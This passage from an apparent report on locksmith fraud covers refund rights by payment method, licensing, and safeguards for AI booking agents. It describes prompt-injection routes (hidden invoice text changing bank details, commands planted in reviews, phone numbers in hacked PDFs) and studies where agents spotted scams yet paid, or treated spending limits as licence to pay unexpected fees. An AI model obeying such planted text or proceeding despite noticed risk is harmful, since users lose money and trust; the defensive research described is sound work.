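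A bait price raises a different problem, because the user is usually happy with what the agent agreed to and disputes only the bill. If the firm promised to open the door for £80 in total, the user owes £80. If it said "from £80", the agreed price is less clear. Where a contract doesn't fix the price, British law limits it to a reasonable one, but only if the user has not yet paid. The locksmith can also argue that the user accepted a new price by signing the invoice at the door. A user who signed because the lock was already in pieces has a good argument against this, but may have to make it in court.

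Laws that let people cancel a contract often exclude emergencies. In Britain, customers normally have 14 days to cancel a service bought by phone, but this right doesn't cover urgent repairs they asked for. The exclusion doesn't extend to extra work sold during the visit, so a customer might still be able to cancel the purchase of an unnecessary second lock.

### After a bill five times the quote

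Suppose an agent in Britain books a locksmith for a total of £80. The worker opens the door, demands £400, and the user pays. The disputed sum is £320, and how much of it the user gets back depends largely on how they paid.

| How the user paid £400 | The worker did the job but overcharged | The worker took the money and did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Up to £320 from the card company, with proof of the quote | £400 from the card company |
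| Debit card | Perhaps £320 through a chargeback, which the locksmith can contest | Probably £400 through a chargeback |
| Bank transfer | Probably nothing from the bank | £300 to £400 from the bank |
| Cash | Only what the user can recover from the worker | Only what the user can recover from the worker |

A British credit card gives the strongest protection. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card company jointly liable when a seller breaks a contract or lies about it, for items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. The user can claim from the card company without pursuing the locksmith first. An itemised bill can complicate a claim because the £100 minimum applies to each item. A card reader registered to a different company can also complicate a claim, because the law requires a link between the seller and whoever received the payment.

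A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment under the card network's rules, usually available for about 120 days. The customer's bank asks the seller's bank for the money back, and the seller can send evidence in reply. A locksmith with an invoice signed by the customer has good evidence. So does a customer with a recording of the dispatcher saying "£80 all in", which is more likely to exist if the customer's agent made the call.

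American credit-card customers can dispute services that a seller did not deliver as agreed, normally within 60 days of the bill. They can also raise their complaints about the seller against the card company if the purchase cost more than $50 and took place in their home state or within 100 miles of home, as a locksmith's visit to their home would. This second right covers only what the customer still owes on the purchase, so customers are better off complaining before they pay the card bill.

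Refunds for bank transfers depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. If a thief empties an account, the bank normally has to refund the money, because the bank chose the security system that failed. If the customer approved a transfer to a locksmith, the bank did what the customer asked. Any complaint is about the customer's deal with the locksmith, and the bank can't tell whether the lock really needed drilling. Reversing such payments freely would also let dishonest customers take back money that locksmiths had earned.

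Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Banks must reimburse up to £85,000 and may hold back up to £100. The scheme does not cover ordinary disputes with a supplier. If a locksmith turned up, opened the door and charged an outrageous amount, a bank would probably treat the case as such a dispute. The United States has no general equivalent.

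A customer who pays in cash has no one but the business to ask for a refund. The customer can complain to the authorities or sue in small-claims court, but needs the business's real name and address to do either. A worker who insists on cash therefore removes most of the customer's protection. CBS News reported that Google's general counsel has given a similar warning about gift cards and wire transfers.

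In all these cases the users made the payments themselves. The two British routes to a refund fit even less well when an agent pays, according to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a London defence and security institute. It gives the hypothetical example of a small business whose agent settles invoices under £1,000. Hidden text in an invoice gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment, because British law allows consent in advance. The reimbursement scheme may not cover the loss either, because it defines a scam as one that deceives "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software.

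RUSI notes that permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. A booking agent usually needs permission to choose, which supports the bank's argument that the user agreed to the risk. The law treats a transfer as authorised even when the person making it was tricked, so it may not help the user to argue that nobody consents to paying a fraudster. Regulators could address this gap in protection by stating that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer.

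For now, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has asked the banks and payment firms it regulates to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities would follow (Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). A bank may refuse these payments if it can't tell who would bear the loss.

### Licences and written estimates

Licensing is meant to stop dishonest or incompetent locksmiths before anyone hires them. Roughly a quarter of American states license locksmiths, and Britain doesn't. An agent can look up a licence, and the state can revoke it. Premium Home Service sent a customer in Cottage Grove, Minnesota, a plumber who failed to fix the problem and turned out to lack the proper licence. The state's labour department penalised him, but the customer had already hired another plumber.

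The evidence that licensing reduces fraud is weak. Texas licenses locksmiths, yet Google v. Asayag began with an unlicensed one there who was impersonating a real business. New York City has long required a licence too, but in Google's records for 2014 and 2015, a larger share of locksmith results was abusive there than in the country as a whole. Big cities attract more fraud for other reasons, so licensing may still have reduced fraud there, but fake listings can be common even where the law requires a licence. A call centre that invents a company can ignore the requirement or quote somebody else's licence number.

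Economists object that licensing raises prices by keeping competitors out. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied this with data from a large American platform for hiring home-improvement workers. Customers paid far more attention to reviews and prices than to whether the platform had verified a licence. Where licensing rules were stricter, competition was weaker and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied or likely to return.

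The study is good evidence that strict rules don't raise ordinary customers' satisfaction, but weaker evidence about fraud. It measured quality partly through ratings, and a customer who can't tell that a lock didn't need drilling may give five stars. It also covered workers on a platform that checked some of their details, while the worst locksmith scams begin with a firm that doesn't exist. Much of the cost of strict rules comes from training requirements and exams, so a cheap register that confirmed a locksmith's identity, address and insurance might give an agent most of the benefit without keeping many people out of the trade.

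Rules on estimates address the bait price more directly. California requires car repairers to give a written estimate and get the customer's consent before charging more. A similar rule for locksmiths would work better if the firm had to send a maximum price before dispatching anyone than if it gave the estimate at the door, where a customer who has waited an hour in the cold may agree to a high price. Nobody appears to have measured how either version affects locksmith fraud.

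Germany's civil code goes further and voids a contract in which one side exploits the other's predicament to charge a grossly disproportionate price. Courts often treat about double the normal price as a sign of such disproportion. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice accepted, in a criminal case, that being locked out of one's home can be such a predicament. The Somerset couple's bill was more than three times what a reputable firm would have charged. Under German law they would therefore have had a strong claim without having to prove what anyone said on the phone, though they would still have had to find the locksmith.

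## Safeguards in the agent itself

A customer who overpays a locksmith may never get the money back, so it matters a great deal whether the agent books that locksmith. The company that builds the agent has the most direct control over this, because it decides which sources the agent acts on, which checks the agent runs and what the agent asks the user.

### What an agent can read and what it should act on

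An agent can use reviews, articles and sellers' descriptions to help choose a vendor, but it should rely only on sources that an attacker can't write to for the vendor's identity, phone number and right to be paid. For example, an agent might read fifty forum posts before deciding that Smith & Sons is the best locksmith nearby, but it shouldn't take the firm's phone number from any of them.

This applies a broader security principle to hiring. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once a model has read untrusted text, the surrounding system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that filters or training can guarantee this, so their designs restrict what the model can do.

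One of their case studies is a product recommender that summarises customer reviews. In the simplest design, one model reads all the reviews together, so a command hidden in a review of one toaster can change what the model writes about every toaster. In the safer design, a separate copy of the model reads each review alone and reports only on fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". A second step combines the results and recommends the best products. A malicious review can still praise its own toaster in every category, as an ordinary fake review could, but it can't change how the system reads any other review.

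The drawback is that someone has to choose the categories in advance, so a report that a locksmith kept a copy of the key would disappear unless a category covered it. The design also does little against false reviews. Forty bought reviews still count as forty good reviews, and a false safety warning posted under an honest plumber's listing still lowers that plumber's score.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a booking assistant settle its plan before it reads anything from a hotel, and have a model without tools rate each hotel. How much this helps depends on the request. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against instruction injection, sorts shopping requests by how much they leave the agent to decide. A request for two more of last month's T-shirt leaves nothing to decide, while a request for the cheapest possible headphones leaves the agent to choose the product. Similarly,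 a request for a locksmith leaves it to choose the firm. Even if the agent decides in advance to search, compare and phone, the attack succeeds if the firm it phones is the attacker's.

Fixed plans also make agents less useful. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested nine defences on 60 open-ended tasks, including shopping, and those that relied on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks. *SecPO* (2026) instead trained a model to resist planted commands, and the model completed 43 of the 60 tasks, as many as before the training. In one task, it found that a pair of shoes was rated 3.2 and correctly bought a replacement rated 4.4. But the training doesn't help if the seller bought the reviews that produced the higher rating.

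*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested a more flexible design on ten mock websites, including a shop, a restaurant-booking site and a travel site. Software hid reviews, adverts and other untrusted text from the agent. When the agent needed something from a review, it queried a second model, which could return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. Agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate attack test, no planted command succeeded.

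However, a false phone number would get through because it is a valid number. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still make the second model return wrong values. They also assume that the site's owner is honest, which is reasonable for a large travel site but not for a fake locksmith's website. The design therefore needs a separate rule about where phone numbers come from.

Signed payments have a similar gap. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) attacked Google's Agent Payments Protocol and found that text in product descriptions could influence the agent's ranking before anyone signed anything. It recommends checks that run outside the model's reasoning.

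### Agents that notice a scam and pay anyway

An agent may be able to recognise fraud and still go along with it. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, agents made the payment or took another harmful step in 11% to 35% of trials. When asked directly whether each site was a scam, the same models identified 97% of them. In 45% of the failures, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead.

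Adding one sentence to the user's request, telling the agent to check for scams before paying or sharing details, cut failures by 24 percentage points on the three models tested. It also reduced completed tasks on honest sites by 3 points. The warning may help less in practice, because every scam site in the test showed a sign of fraud before the final step, and actual scam sites may not. Two models that were allowed to consult other websites never did so in 100 trials, so developers should build outside checks into the software as required steps.

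### Checking who the firm is

A licence register is a strong identity check because a public agency controls its contents. In California, customers can verify a locksmith's licence online, according to the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Consumer Tips for Hiring a Locksmith*. The Maryland Department of Labor licenses locksmith businesses and registers the employees who do the work, so a customer could in principle check the employee who arrives.

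A licence lookup lets an agent reject an invented firm that has no licence. A firm that quotes somebody else's licence number will still pass unless the agent also compares the name and contact details. The lookup also doesn't show whether a licensed firm charges fairly. It takes only seconds, but most American states have no register of locksmiths, and Illinois plans to stop licensing them in 2029, according to Locksmith Ledger's *The Future of Locksmith Licensing*. Where there is no register, an agent could use a trade association's member list or a platform's own licence screening, though both leave out many honest firms.

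The agent should then take the phone number from the register, if it lists one, or from the firm's own website. This protects against altered listings and planted numbers, but not against an invented firm with its own website. The agent should find the website through the register or an old invoice, because someone who changed the phone number on a map listing may also have changed the web link beside it.

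Relying on websites also rules out honest firms whose sites block agents. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues visited 555 merchants' sites using two automated programs that identified themselves. On 18.9% of the sites, neither program could read the home page. The merchants were clients of two payment companies, so the rate for local locksmiths may be quite different.

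An agent can also compare reviews and give less weight to reviews from new accounts, sudden bursts of praise, and groups of accounts that praise the same firms. The corroboration rule that Zendel and colleagues tested used similar signs.

A model that reads each review alone can't detect that thirty of them share a phrase. Ordinary software can compare their dates and wording instead, without the risk of following commands in the text. These comparisons may still miss a seller who slowly buys reviews from real customers, and they may make an honest new firm look suspicious if its first ten customers all review it in the same week.

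### Checking the price

Taking the lowest of several quotes favours bait prices, so an agent can first discard any quote far below the others. If five firms quote $49, $160, $175, $190 and $210, the middle quote is $175, and discarding anything under half of that removes the $49 quote. This rule fails if most of the firms are fraudulent, as does taking the middle quote. It also fails if the fraudster quotes $150, and it sometimes rejects a genuine bargain. Past customers' final bills would be a better benchmark, if operators collected them.

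With a written all-in price, the user can hold the firm to its quote. Before the firm sends anyone, the agent asks for a text or email that names the firm and states the most the customer could pay, including the call-out, labour, parts and tax. Agents can't count on finding this total online. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the full cost at only 18. In a leaflet, the California Department of Consumer Affairs advises customers to check that the receipt lists all parts, services and the full amount charged, but a receipt comes too late to prevent an inflated bill.

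De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also grade evidence by what it could prove in a dispute. An agent's record shows only what the agent reports having seen, while an offer signed by the merchant shows that the merchant committed to the terms. A text from the locksmith stating a maximum price probably falls between the two. The text won't stop a worker from demanding more, and a fraudster can text a false maximum. An honest locksmith may not know the price before seeing the lock, so the agent should accept two maximums, one for opening the lock undamaged and one for drilling and replacing it.

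### Limiting what the agent can give away

An agent can ask for quotes without giving the home address. The California Department of Consumer Affairs warns that dishonest technicians may sell information about a house's security to burglars.

The surest way to withhold the address is to keep it out of the calling model's context until the user approves a firm. Telling the model to be discreet is less reliable, since most of the assistants Gomaa and colleagues tested gave away private details in a large share of attacks. Withholding the address has little downside, although some firms may refuse to quote without it. This safeguard doesn't help once the agent has chosen a fraudulent firm.

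A spending limit caps what the agent itself can pay. It can stop a large deposit to a fake firm, but not an inflated bill that the user pays at the door, and it may block a legitimate purchase that costs more than expected. Some agents in ScamWorld also treated the limit as permission to pay unexpected fees or private individuals. Payment software should therefore enforce the limit and check that the receiving account belongs to the chosen firm. Agents in ScamWorld went ahead with 28% of scams involving payments, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

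### Do users examine what they confirm?

Google's agents ask the user to confirm purchases, but this helps only if users look at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also had an outside firm show 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, among routine ones. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

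The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

A booking agent asks fewer questions, and most of its users aren't programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request. About a third approved $12 travel insurance, and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass, though some may have wanted them.

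Another group set standing rules beforehand and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for most of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. A user who sets a booking agent to "always ask" may therefore get less protection than the setting appears to offer.

People rarely notice when someone has compromised their agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had manipulated, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to verify.

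The design of the confirmation screen can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, and each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
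|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and even with the best screen, almost a quarter of the unsafe requests got through. A clearer layout doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and more confidently, but not noticeably more accurately.

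A booking agent should probably interrupt the user once, when it has chosen a firm. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were frustrated when an agent chose between several valid options without consulting them. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. The confirmation screen should show where the firm's phone number came from and the most the job could cost, because the firm's name alone gives the user little to judge by.

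### A defended booking at eleven at night

Suppose someone locked out of a flat in Sacramento, California, asks an agent for a locksmith. A defended agent could work like this:

1. Software fixes the order of the steps and the sources that can supply a phone number before the agent reads any listing.
2. The agent collects ten names from map and search results. Separate copies of the model score the reviews, while ordinary software looks for suspicious patterns among them.
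3. The agent looks up each firm in the state register and drops any it can't match. It takes phone numbers only from the register or the firm's own website.
4. It calls five firms at once, gives only the district and type of lock, and asks for the most the job could cost. It discards very low quotes.
5. It asks the best remaining firm to text its name and two maximum prices, say $160 to open the lock and $290 to drill and replace it.
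6. The user sees the firm, the source of its number and both prices on one screen. If the user approves, the software releases the address.
7. The user checks the worker's firm and prices against the text before work starts, and pays by credit card.

An invented locksmith firm has a map listing, sixty bought reviews and a website with a matching phone number. The agent finds no licence and rejects it. If the firm has borrowed a real locksmith's licence number, the agent should find that locksmith's contact details and call him instead. In Britain, where there is no licence register to check, the invented firm could reach step 4 and lie about its price. The user would then have to rely on the written price and the credit card.

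A hijacked listing shows a real, licensed firm with genuine reviews, so it passes the first checks. To reach the real firm, the agent ignores the number on the listing and calls the one on the firm's own website. If it can't find a trusted number, it tries another locksmith.

The agent also can't call a phone number planted in a hacked PDF or a photograph, because the dialling software accepts numbers only from the two approved sources. Skipping a firm works less well when the firm is an airline, since only that airline may be able to change the ticket.

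**A real trader who inflates the bill** has a valid licence and answers his own phone. If he quotes $49, the agent discards the quote. If he agrees to $160 in writing and then demands $600 at the door, the user can send him away or pay by card and dispute the extra $440. But he could drill a lock he could have opened undamaged and charge the agreed $290. The agent would have no way to tell that the user had paid $130 for unnecessary work.

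| Safeguard | Invented firm | Hijacked listing | Planted number | Real trader who inflates the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence register | Catches it, unless it borrows a licence | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Number from the register or firm's own site | Misses it if it has its own site | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Review history | May catch it | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it |
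| Discarding low quotes | Catches a very low bait price | Catches a very low bait price | Catches a very low bait price | Catches a very low bait price |
| Written all-in price | Helps in a dispute | Helps in a dispute | Helps in a dispute | Helps in a dispute, but not with unnecessary work |
| Withholding the address | Protects it unless the agent picks the firm | Same | Same | Same |
| Spending limit | Caps a deposit | Caps a deposit | Caps a deposit | Misses a bill paid at the door |
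| User confirmation | Unreliable | Helps if the user knows the real number | Helps if the user knows the real number | Unreliable |
| **What remains** | Places without a register, and well-copied identities | Firms with no trusted number | Companies with no trusted number | Unnecessary work within the agreed price |

Nobody appears to have tested this combination of safeguards on real bookings, so the table shows what each should do in principle.

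### Small firms, urgent jobs and published rules

These checks favour established businesses. A new California locksmith company pays $500 for its first licence and $300 every two years to renew it, according to Locksmith Ledger's *Locksmith Licensing* (2024). Requirements can take much longer to meet in other states. *Locksmith Licensing*, from the Institute for Justice, an American law firm that campaigns against many licensing rules, puts the time lost at 1,095 days in New Jersey and zero in nine other states. An agent that also requires a website and years of reviews may never call a competent locksmith who has just started out.

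An agent can reduce this harm by treating a lack of evidence about a firm differently from evidence against it. It could reject a firm whose phone number doesn't match the one on its own website, but keep a licensed firm that has only two reviews. It could also reserve one of its five calls for a newcomer. The software behind Hossain and colleagues' screens similarly distinguishes "unknown" from "violation", although the strict version they tested blocked both.

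Someone locked out at night may object to any delay. Register lookups take seconds and the agent can make its calls in parallel, but waiting for a written price could add several minutes. The operator could do much of the checking in advance and keep a list of approved locksmiths for each district. Car insurers sometimes have such lists, and the California Department of Consumer Affairs advises drivers who are locked out to call their insurer first. If someone is in danger, the user should call the emergency services instead of waiting for quotes.

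Fraudsters can also adapt to rules they know about. If an operator publishes the price below which it treats a quote as suspicious, a fraudster can quote just above it. If it publishes a list of suspicious review patterns, sellers can avoid them. Operators can keep these details private and change them often, but some attacks will still get through. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check for coding agents, Anthropic strengthened the check, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

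Rules about trusted sources are more durable, because knowing that an agent relies on a state register doesn't let a fraudster edit the register. He could apply for licences, but at California's $500 each, licensing 15,000 invented locksmith companies, roughly the number of fake profiles alleged in the Premium Home Service case, would cost $7.5 million. Licensing one real company and having its workers drill locks that don't need drilling would be much cheaper.
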